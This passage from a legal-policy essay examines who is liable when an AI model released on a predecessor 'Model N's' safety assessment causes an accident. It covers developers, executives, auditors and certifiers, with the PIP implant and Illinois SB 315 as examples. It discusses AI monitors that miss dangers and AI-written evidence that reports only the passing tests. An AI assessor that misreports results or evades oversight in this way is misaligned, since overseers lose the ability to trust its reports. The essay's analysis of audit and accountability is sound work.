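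The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* describes several provisions that would matter in the Model N case. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own commercial use, which could cover an in-house assessor. Courts could not enforce terms that unreasonably limit liability in contracts between developers and deployers, the businesses that use AI systems. This might remove the $2 million cap if a court treated the buyer of an assessor as a deployer. The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the accident happened earlier.

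Hawley's second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, focuses on hacking by AI agents. On October 1, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the two had introduced it. Hawley had said it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is a fault standard that is harder to prove than negligence. An executive who sincerely relied on Model N might well have been careless without being reckless.

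Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act comes closest to true strict liability. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. It would also make it easier for third parties, such as people who never used the model, to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. But it is at an earlier stage than the other two, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.

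A Rhode Island bill, pending in June 2025, falls between fault and strict liability. According to AI Frontiers, a developer would have to compensate non-users harmed by its AI if the AI's conduct would be negligent or intentional in a human. The court would presume that the AI had the necessary state of mind, and the developer could try to rebut this. The rule resembles an employer's liability for its staff. A delivery company, for example, pays for a driver's careless crash even if it hired and trained the driver well. Like the malfunction doctrine, the rule would help less with subtle errors, because a careful human expert might also have made them.

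### Arguments for and against strict liability

Weil's case for strict liability rests partly on a gap in existing law. According to Stanciuc, Weil warns that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, with nobody legally liable. Negligence law would cover some of these cases, but not those in which the developer was careful or the victims can't prove it was careless. At the September hearing that Roll Call covered, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, although he thinks existing law is flexible enough to support some claims.

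Porcaro adds that strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care required. It would also stop AI companies from leaving the public to pay for their accidents. The first advantage is smaller if a court has to apply the *Restatement* first, because the judge must then decide how much risk remains after reasonable care. A legislature could avoid this by naming the activity in a statute, which Porcaro thinks state legislatures could easily do.

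Critics worry most about innovation. Reason argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy, and at the hearing several Republican senators stressed the need to keep up with China. The economic version of this objection is serious. Suppose a carefully reviewed model would bring its developer $30 million in profit and its users another $50 million in benefits, with an expected loss to outsiders of $40 million. Releasing it would produce a net benefit of $40 million, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $10 million and so would not release the model.

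The developer could solve this by charging users more, if they would pay. In markets where they would not, a subsidy might make more sense than letting the developer injure strangers without compensating them. Negligence can also lead to the opposite mistake. If the users' benefits were only $5 million, the release would do more harm than good, but a careful developer would still earn $30 million from it and would probably owe the victims nothing. Congress could apply the same rule to every company that supplies the American market, including Chinese ones. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent who can receive lawsuits, though collecting damages might still be difficult.

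In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) raises two other possible side effects. AI companies might move into their customers' businesses, perhaps because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes would rather control how its models are used. Strict liability might also curtail open-source AI. A developer that has published a model can't monitor its users, withdraw the model after an accident or charge for the added risk.

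The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The exemption seems sensible for a volunteer who publishes a small program, but less so for a model that could cause a $5 billion accident, since a developer that can't recall a model after publishing it has more reason to be sure of its safety assessment first. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to the most capable models and hold anyone who substantially modifies such a model liable for the result, as the directive already does for modified products.

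Small companies are a harder problem. AI Frontiers argues that large developers can absorb legal costs that smaller ones can't, and that relying heavily on liability is premature while the technology is poorly understood. Strict liability would at least spare small companies the expense of proving they were careful. But they might not be able to pay for a serious accident, and Kahn's newsletter reports that Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy.

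American courts' preference for negligence also has merit, because other developers can learn from a negligence verdict what courts expect of them. From a strict liability verdict, they learn only that an accident was expensive. But negligence requires judges to say which precautions a developer should have taken, so AI Frontiers' concern that judges without technical expertise will shape AI development in unintended ways applies more strongly to negligence than to strict liability. A legislature could get some of the benefits of both by making developers of the most capable models pay for physical harm regardless of fault and reserving punitive damages for reckless ones. As Ramakrishnan notes, the chance of punitive damages would still give victims a reason to investigate.

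## Holding executives and directors to account

Under both negligence and strict liability, the company usually pays the damages. In the Model N case, the developer might owe $5 billion while the executive who approved the release owes nothing. Claimants also mostly sue companies. In November 2026, four groups asked a California court for an order against five leading AI developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes several chief executives on the dangers of AI but names none of them as defendants.

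### Why the company usually pays

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It owes its own debts and is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, and directors and officers aren't liable just because of their positions.

Directors and officers owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. If the Model N executive's carelessness cost the developer $5 billion, the developer could sue the executive. Boards seldom sue their colleagues, so the law allows a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf after showing that the board can't decide fairly whether to sue. Any money recovered goes to the company, so it would help the accident's victims only if the company couldn't otherwise pay them, for example because it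 was bankrupt.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a stated public benefit and the people the company affects, as well as shareholders' interests. But Delaware law, which governs most large American companies because they are incorporated there, lets only shareholders with a sizable stake sue to enforce that duty.

Even shareholders face the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted properly and do not second-guess their decisions. Lori Will, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, explains in *Back to Basics* (2026) that the only question is whether the directors were "faithful and informed." Delaware courts treat directors as uninformed only if they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, so ordinary carelessness doesn't overcome the presumption.

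Many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for any breach of the duty of care. Troutman Pepper's *Proposed Amendments to DGCL Broaden Corporate Autonomy and Stockholders’ Rights* (2022) describes a plan to let charters excuse officers as well. Delaware adopted the plan, but officers can still owe damages in a derivative suit.

If someone wins a claim against an executive, the company can often pay. This is called indemnification, and the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* and the sections after it set the limits. Under section 145, if the accident's victims sued the executive, the company could cover the legal fees, any settlement and the judgment. To qualify, the executive must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed the decision was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a derivative suit, the company can cover only expenses, and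 if the executive loses, the company needs a court's permission to cover even those.

Companies can also buy insurance for losses they aren't allowed to indemnify. Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, found no standard exclusion for claims about reliance on AI, although policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and crime. They suggest adding a clause to indemnification agreements that treats directors as acting in good faith when they rely on information from the company's officers, even if AI produced it. The clause isn't meant to excuse directors from overseeing the company, but it would make it harder to argue that trusting Model N was in itself bad faith.

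### Taking part in the wrong

Officers who personally take part in a wrong are liable for it even if they were acting for the company. A delivery driver who runs someone over is liable along with the employer, and the same principle applies to a chief executive. This principle gives the victims their most direct claim against the Model N executive.

The principle applies less clearly to a careless decision made in an office. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the directors of a housing association had ordered a resident to disconnect outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary, and an intruder then attacked her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally because they allegedly knew of the danger and made it worse. In *Canter v. Koehring* (1973), Louisiana's highest court held that officers aren't personally liable just because they have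 general responsibility for a company's operations. An officer who carefully delegates a task to a responsible subordinate is liable only if the officer knew, or should have known, that the subordinate was doing it badly.

The Model N executive approved this release and skipped this review, which looks like personal participation. The delegation defense fits badly because Model N is a tool rather than a responsible subordinate. The executive could argue that the engineers who ran Model N were the subordinates, but this would help only if their job included checking its conclusions.

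The victims would still have to prove negligence and causation, and the case against the executive could be weaker than the case against the company. If an engineer knew that Model N had a poor record and never told the executive, a court could attribute the engineer's knowledge to the company but not to the executive. Even if the victims won, they might not recover much money. An executive with $50 million could pay only 1% of the loss, and the company would probably cover the judgment unless the executive had acted in bad faith.

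### The duty of oversight

Derivative suits can also challenge a failure to supervise. The duty to supervise comes from *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors. Under the test the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the shareholder has to show bad faith. In 2023, a ruling involving McDonald's extended the duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility.

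Because directors' duty of oversight is a duty of loyalty, a charter clause that excuses carelessness doesn't remove it, as Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains. But claims that directors breached it usually fail, and Delaware judges have called this perhaps the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. Davis Polk's *We secured dismissal of a putative derivative action* describes the recent dismissal of one such suit, against directors of Equinix, a data-center company. Pointing out that some directors had signed important securities filings or sat on relevant committees wasn't enough to let the shareholder sue without first asking the board to act.

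The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim can succeed when the risk is central to the business. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and three people died after eating products contaminated with listeria. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing the subject. Managers had received worrying test results but apparently hadn't passed them on. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that nominal compliance didn't show that the board was monitoring food safety, and that the board couldn't leave managers to decide whether to mention it. The court let the case proceed, and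 Irvin and colleagues report that the parties settled for $60 million.

If a company can't survive without safe products, its directors can hardly say in good faith that safety was a detail to leave to others. Shareholders could make the same argument about a company that makes only advanced AI models. Under this reasoning, directors don't have to guarantee safety, but publishing a safety framework wouldn't be enough if the board never learned whether anyone followed it.

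The directors might reply that the risk of an accident is a business risk, and that the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risk in a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. That reply is weaker now that California's SB 53 has made following a safety framework a matter of legal compliance for large developers.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera considers how courts might approach one. Directors aren't liable just because an AI monitor missed a danger, since they can't consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. But they may be liable if they ignore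 signs that the monitor is failing. Suppose a developer's monitors flagged 100,000 transcripts a week in the spring and only 20,000 in the fall, while its agents did twice as much work. The drop might mean there were fewer problems, but a board that saw those figures and didn't ask about them would find it hard to defend itself.

*AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026) describes a gap in this protection. In its hypothetical, a company's AI system catches illegal payments only 40% of the time, yet the directors may escape liability because they had a system. A board that relied on an assessor that missed most serious flaws could similarly escape liability, so long as nobody had told the board about the misses. Courts could narrow this gap without changing the test. If a board relies on an AI system to monitor its most important risk and never asks how often the system is wrong, it is hard to say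 that the board tried in good faith to monitor that risk.

In the basic Model N case, an oversight claim would probably fail, because one bad decision isn't a sustained failure to supervise and the executive sincerely believed the estimate. The result could change if the executive knew that Model N had already missed several flaws.

It could also change if the developer's framework had promised an independent human review. Directors and officers can't knowingly make a company break the law, even to earn it money. An executive who knew about the promise, and knew that the law required the company to keep it, would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and probably indemnification too. The strongest derivative claim against the executive would then be that they knowingly made the company break the law. Shareholders have started to sue over AI on a similar theory. The D&O Diary (2026)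 reports suits accusing the directors of Microsoft and Adobe of knowingly allowing the companies to infringe copyright while developing AI.

### Relying on a report under section 141(e)

Directors can also defend themselves by showing that they relied on someone else. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware statute, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. The same protection covers reports from any other person whom the company selected with reasonable care, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expertise.

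The Model N executive may not be able to use this defense. The statute mentions directors and members of board committees but not officers, so it would help a chief executive only with decisions made as a board member.

Suppose instead that the board approved the release after reading Model N's assessment. Mojica argues that an AI system doesn't fit any of the statute's categories, since it isn't an officer, an employee, a committee or an expert who can bear responsibility. The statute's wording mostly supports her. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person", which implies that "person" on its own can include a firm, such as the banks and law firms boards often rely on. But a firm can sign a contract and pay damages, and no law treats Model N as a person of any kind.

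A director might instead invoke the statute's protection for relying on "records of the corporation," since those words don't mention a person and the developer presumably kept a copy of Model N's assessment. That reading is too broad, because if filing a report made it a protected record, boards would never have to choose their experts carefully.

According to Mondaq, directors therefore have to rely on the people who use and check the AI system. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Oversight of AI* (2026) says that directors can rely on a chief technology officer for updates about AI. But it isn't settled whether they keep their protection if that officer in turn relied on AI. Mojica finds that every case under section 141(e) so far has involved information that people produced. Delaware's legislature doesn't seem to have clarified the point this year, since Richards,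 Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes only to three other sections.

A court probably wouldn't protect a board that received Model N's assessment from an employee who had merely attached it to an email. The statute, read literally, might, because it requires expertise and careful selection only for outsiders. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who knew little about the sale agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance," and that the chief executive's talk didn't. An employee who can't say how Model N reached 0.1%, or how often it misses serious flaws, is no better informed than that chief executive was.

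The board's protection should therefore depend on what the employee added. Directors are relying on a person's judgment about a tool if the chief scientist tells them that staff planted 300 flaws and Model N found them all, but they are relying on the tool itself if the chief scientist only passes on the figure. If an employee's name were enough, a company could protect its board by putting one on every AI report, and that employee could end up taking the blame as another of Elish's crumple zones.

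Oddly, if the developer hires an outside firm that uses AI to assess the new model, the directors might be protected in relying on the firm's report, even though they couldn't have relied directly on the same AI system in-house. This is because the firm is legally a person. The directors would still have to choose the firm carefully and reasonably believe it was an expert.

The closest Delaware ruling so far concerns a contract rather than section 141(e). Krafton, a South Korean game company, had bought a studio and promised up to $250 million more if its games sold well. Krafton's chief executive wanted to avoid paying. A colleague warned him that firing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. He consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel but later produced a plan to pressure the studio. Krafton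 followed most of it. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) held that Krafton had broken the contract and reinstated the studio's chief executive.

The chats were useful evidence of Krafton's motives, although its chief executive admitted deleting some of them. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' prompts may not be confidential if they aren't part of seeking legal advice. So if the Model N executive had asked a chatbot whether anyone would notice a missing review, shareholders could probably read the question.

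### What the company told investors

Executives can also be liable for what they say about safety. Under the general American rule against securities fraud, investors must show that an executive made a false or misleading statement intentionally or recklessly. An executive who sincerely believed Model N's estimate would have a good defense, unless they also made up a fact, for example by claiming that outside experts had reviewed the model.

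Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter. It applies to the registration statement, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, and its November offering made section 11 relevant to a leading AI developer. If an important statement in the document is false or misleading when the document takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue without proving intent or even carelessness. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, every director and the banks that sold the shares.

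The company has almost no defense, but the individuals can escape liability by showing due diligence, meaning that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement was true. If a named expert made the statement, they need only show that they had no reason to doubt it. But the expert must have a profession that lends authority to the statement and must consent in writing. Model N can't meet these conditions, so directors who repeat its conclusions have to investigate for themselves. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a court held even a newly appointed outside director liable because he had accepted management's assurances without checking them.

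Most safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe our newest model presents very little risk." In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. An investor reading that a model presents very little risk might well assume that somebody independent had tested it. If the only basis was an assessment by the model's predecessor, omitting that fact would probably be misleading.

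Suppose the Model N developer had used that sentence to sell $10 billion of shares, and the price fell by 30% after the accident revealed how the company had assessed the model. Investors could claim up to $3 billion, less any part of the fall that the defendants could show had other causes. If the executive had signed the registration statement, this would be the claim most likely to succeed against them personally. A head of safety who neither signed it nor sat on the board wouldn't be liable under section 11.

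The money would go to investors, though, not to the people injured in the accident. Insurance would probably pay much of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission considers indemnification for these claims to be against public policy, but companies can still insure their directors against them.

Prominent warnings reduce the risk of such a suit. According to the Platkin complaint, Anthropic's amended registration statement warned that harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Investors can hardly claim that Anthropic hid that possibility. But a general warning wouldn't excuse a false statement about how the company had tested a particular model. VandeHei and Allen point out that candor can also help accident victims in court. Securities lawyers and litigators may therefore give an executive opposite advice about how much to disclose.

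### Criminal liability without intent

The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets prosecutors convict senior people who did not intend or even know about an offense. It comes mainly from *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and a senior colleague assured Park that the staff were dealing with the problem. When inspectors found rats again, prosecutors charged Park personally. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and hadn't done so. A similar problem in Philadelphia also counted against him, because it had given him reason to doubt his system of delegation. Defendants can avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

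Park paid $250 in fines, but the doctrine can lead to prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose products had caused a large salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors accepted that neither executive had known the eggs were contaminated.

The Model N executive had authority like Park's, since they could have stopped the release. If Model N had missed similar flaws before, the comparison would be even closer. But the doctrine applies only to offenses that don't require intent, and courts have mostly used it in food and drug cases. California's and New York's AI safety laws impose civil penalties, so they don't create such an offense. A prosecution would probably fail unless the new model fell under a law such as the one on medical devices, which can cover diagnostic software.

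### Whether executives should face more liability

As things stand, victims who could prove negligence against the developer would have a fair chance of proving it against the Model N executive too. Investors would have a better chance if the executive had signed a misleading registration statement. In both cases someone else would probably pay, and the executive could keep most of what they had earned from releasing the model on time. This is the best argument for more personal liability. Compensating those harmed is a weaker argument, because few executives could pay for a $5 billion accident.

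Will argues that fear of lawsuits would make directors too cautious, since a judge who knows how a decision turned out can easily condemn it. She also thinks that oversight liability has already spread too far, and that companies sometimes settle baseless claims because fighting them costs more. Her reasoning works well for shareholders, who chose to invest, share in the profits and can spread their money among many companies, but less well for people near an AI accident, to whom none of this applies. Will says that other laws should set the boundaries within which companies pursue profit, so her view leaves room for a law that protects outsiders by penalizing executives directly.

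A more practical problem is that executives have a reason to avoid warnings if they are personally liable only for the ones they saw. Making them liable for every accident would remove that reason, but it would punish careful people for bad luck and produce the scapegoats that Danaher fears. It would also do little to change the mind of an executive who really believed that the risk was 0.1%.

A narrower rule could penalize executives who approve a major release without knowing how the AI assessor was tested, or who knowingly break a published safety promise. Some financial regulators already name a responsible manager in advance, which makes it easier to know whom to ask. The penalty could be a few years' pay, and the executive could not be indemnified or insured against it. That is small compared with the harm but large enough to matter to the executive, who could avoid it by asking for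 the assessor's miss rate before signing.

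## Holding auditors and outside evaluators to account

An executive who wants to know an AI assessor's miss rate can pay an outside evaluator to measure it. If the evaluator measures it badly and reports a reassuring figure, the victims of an accident may want to sue the evaluator as well as the developer. Their chances of success depend largely on what the evaluator agreed to do and what kind of loss the victims suffered.

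### Evaluators, auditors and certifiers

An evaluator runs tests on a model and reports the results, as METR and Apollo Research do. An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. A certifier grants or refuses the approval the developer needs to release the model. People in the field use these words loosely, and one firm may do more than one of these jobs.

An evaluator deserves blame for running a test carelessly or for sounding more confident than the test justifies, but not usually for missing a danger that nobody asked it to look for. An auditor deserves blame for failing to notice that the developer broke a commitment. If the developer's framework allowed Model N to assess its successor, and the developer followed that procedure, an auditor could correctly report full compliance a week before the accident. A good auditor would also point out that the procedure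 was weak, but the developer is responsible for having chosen it.

A certifier bears more responsibility than an evaluator that only gives advice, because its refusal would have stopped the release. Causation is also easier to prove against a certifier. Suppose a careful reviewer would have had a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and the developer would have had an 80% chance of acting on the finding. The combined chance is 48%, so a claim against a careless evaluator fails the but-for test, which requires more than 50%. A certifier that found the flaw could have refused approval whatever the developer wanted, so the 60% chance is enough.

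### Why investors seldom recover from auditors

Most of the law on careless auditors concerns accountants. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. More than $700,000 of the assets were fictitious, and a company that relied on the certificate lost the money it lent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared that one blunder could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." But he allowed a new trial on fraud, because accountants who certify that they know something is true when they don't know it may be deceiving people.

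The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, and alleged that the accounts should have shown a loss. The judges held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty of care. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company, but Caparo had used it to decide what to buy.

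Some American states go further than New York and let people recover if they belong to a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on the report. Even so, an investor who bought a developer's shares after reading an evaluator's favorable report on the company's website would probably recover nothing from the evaluator. The main exception is section 11 of the Securities Act, under which an evaluator that agrees to be named as an expert in a registration statement can be liable to investors for the part it wrote.

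### Physical harm to strangers

Cardozo's worry is weaker when people are injured, since an accident can hurt only a limited number of people and the victims did not choose to rely on anyone. Under Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which many American courts follow, people who carelessly provide a service they should recognize as necessary to protect others can be liable for the resulting physical harm. The rule applies even to free services, so a nonprofit evaluator that charges nothing isn't exempt.

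The victims must also satisfy at least one of three conditions. Suppose the developer had bought the $20 million review from an outside firm, which carelessly missed the flaw:

- The carelessness increased the risk. The firm would reply that the model was already dangerous and that a bad review left it no worse. Courts often accept this.
- The firm took over a duty that the developer owed to the public. This might be true if the developer handed over the whole assessment, but probably not if the firm only supplemented the developer's own tests.
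- Someone relied on the firm's work, and the harm followed from that. An email saying "the outside review is clean, so we can cancel ours" would be very useful to the victims.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware used this rule to let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher proceed with his claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, the private testing body that had approved the extinguisher's design. An AI evaluator is in a similar position if its testing was supposed to protect the public. But an evaluator that agreed to test only whether a model helps with biological weapons has not undertaken to protect people from hacking. Section 324A also doesn't cover purely financial losses.

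### The PIP breast implants

Europe has already had long litigation over a certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, write that hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time the fraud came out in 2010. PIP went bankrupt that year. Its insurer owed at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, so the women needed to find someone else who could pay.

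One candidate was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. A manufacturer could not sell breast implants in the European Union until a "notified body" had assessed them, and PIP chose TÜV. TÜV says in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it certified PIP's quality management system and never tested the implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. So TÜV had a certifier's power over sales, but much of its work was closer to an auditor's.

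Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. A German appeals court held that certification existed to get products onto the market, so TÜV owed patients no duty of care. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court what EU medical device rules required.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the device. The body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but it must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to national law.

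Schmitt lost in the end, and TÜV Rheinland says German courts have dismissed claims against it in more than 240 decisions. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain dismissed claims too.

French courts disagreed with them and with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeals court reversed that decision. Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. Another large group of claims reached the Cour de cassation after an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in February 2021. Cour de cassation (2023) agreed that TÜV had failed in its duties. PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. PIP hid its purchases of the unauthorized gel but did not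 falsify its records of the approved gel, so the auditors could have found the mismatch. It should have prompted a surprise visit, and asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed the fraud.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe the fraud differently. They say PIP falsified invoices to make it seem that it had bought the expected amount of medical gel, which would give TÜV a much better excuse. The French finding is probably more reliable because it came from a criminal investigation.

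The amount TÜV owes depends partly on when it should have noticed the fraud. The appeals court had held it responsible from April 2001. The Cour de cassation quashed that part of the decision, because the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV could have spotted the mismatch only at its November 2004 audit, and sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. In a separate ruling that February, the court in Aix had awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The main case had more than 8,500 parties opposing TÜV, so awards of that size could total well over €100 million.

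The courts also started from different facts. In Schmitt's case, the judges understood that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French judges relied on the auditors' admission that they had checked the purchasing records. A certifier liable only for warnings it has seen has a reason to avoid seeing them, just as an executive does, unless courts also treat failing to check the most basic records as careless. Those records would include the amount of gel an implant maker bought, or an AI assessor's miss rate.

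### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, will require independent annual audits of large AI developers from January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from making companies describe their safety processes to making them show that the processes work.

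The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the signed version, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe, and an annual audit might take place months after a release. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and a good auditor could use that requirement to ask how the company knows that its AI assessor works.

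The bill bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The bill sets no penalty for a careless auditor. It doesn't give victims a new right to sue, but it preserves their rights under other laws, so an injured person could still try to bring a claim under section 324A.

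### Contracts that limit liability or access

Evaluators can protect themselves with contract terms that cap what they owe the developer, say that nobody else may rely on their report, or require the developer to pay any claims against them. A cap doesn't bind an injured stranger who never agreed to it. A warning against relying on the report could defeat an investor's claim, but would be less useful against a bystander, who needs to show only that the developer relied on the report. The developer's promise to pay claims protects the evaluator only while the developer is solvent.

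The developer can also limit what the evaluator sees, as Anthropic did in one of METR's reviews. METR could hardly be blamed for missing something in logs it never received. But an evaluator with poor access should say so and limit its conclusions. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence to reach a view normally say so in a disclaimer of opinion. An evaluator that calls a model safe after the developer has withheld relevant records has taken on a risk it could have refused.

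SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits protect trade secrets, but if the auditor has no notes, both it and the victims of an accident would struggle to prove whether the audit had been careful.

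### When an AI wrote the developer's evidence

An auditor who reads only Model N's assessment learns only what Model N concluded, so the auditor also needs records that Model N did not write. The PIP auditors could have compared gel purchases with implant production, and an AI auditor can make a similar comparison. If the company's computing logs show 40 runs of a test and the assessment reports only the 10 that the new model passed, something is wrong.

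In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported about $19 million in inventory and customer debts that did not exist. American auditors then began to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers directly what they owed, instead of relying only on the client's paperwork. The equivalent for an AI audit would be to rerun some tests and to plant flaws without disclosing them to the developer's AI assessor.

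Sampling can catch common errors with little work. If Model N's summaries misreport 5% of the test results, a random sample of 60 results has about a 95% chance of including at least one misreported result. If they misreport 1%, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. But sampling won't catch the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which many accurate results rest on one false assumption. To catch that, the auditor has to identify the main assumptions and ask a person who understands them to defend each one.

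AI authorship alone might not count as a warning sign under the European rule in *Schmitt*, which requires evidence about the device in question. In an American negligence case, an auditor could not defend itself by saying that it never asked who wrote the evidence. At a minimum, an auditor should make the developer identify the parts of the evidence that an AI wrote, and should get the raw results behind those parts and report any part that nobody could check.

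Auditors will also want to use AI to read millions of log entries, and they should be allowed to. They should choose a model from a different family, test it on known errors and describe its role in the report. If only an AI examined the logs, a lead auditor who signs a statement that "we examined the logs" may be claiming knowledge they don't have, which Cardozo said accountants must not do.

### Safe harbors for audited developers

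Some people would reward developers that accept outside review by giving them a safe harbor, a rule that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies supervised by the government certify AI developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, from the same year, would have given certified developers some protection against claims for injury and property damage. Ohio has a comparable rule for data breaches, which gives companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework a defense to certain claims.

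The best argument for a safe harbor is that it could make developers more open. If the developer were protected when it disclosed everything to the auditor, it would have less reason to avoid measuring Model N's miss rate for fear of creating evidence against itself. This might work well for an honest but nervous company, but it would do little about a company like PIP, which would lie to get the certificate.

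The danger is that a developer ends up paying its auditor for immunity. Complete immunity would save a strictly liable developer an expected $100 million, far more than any plausible audit fee, and the $20 million review would no longer save it anything. An executive who believed Model N's estimate would value the same immunity at only $5 million, so the developers most eager to buy it would tend to be those who privately thought their models were dangerous, and they would look for an undemanding auditor. SB 315's ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract.

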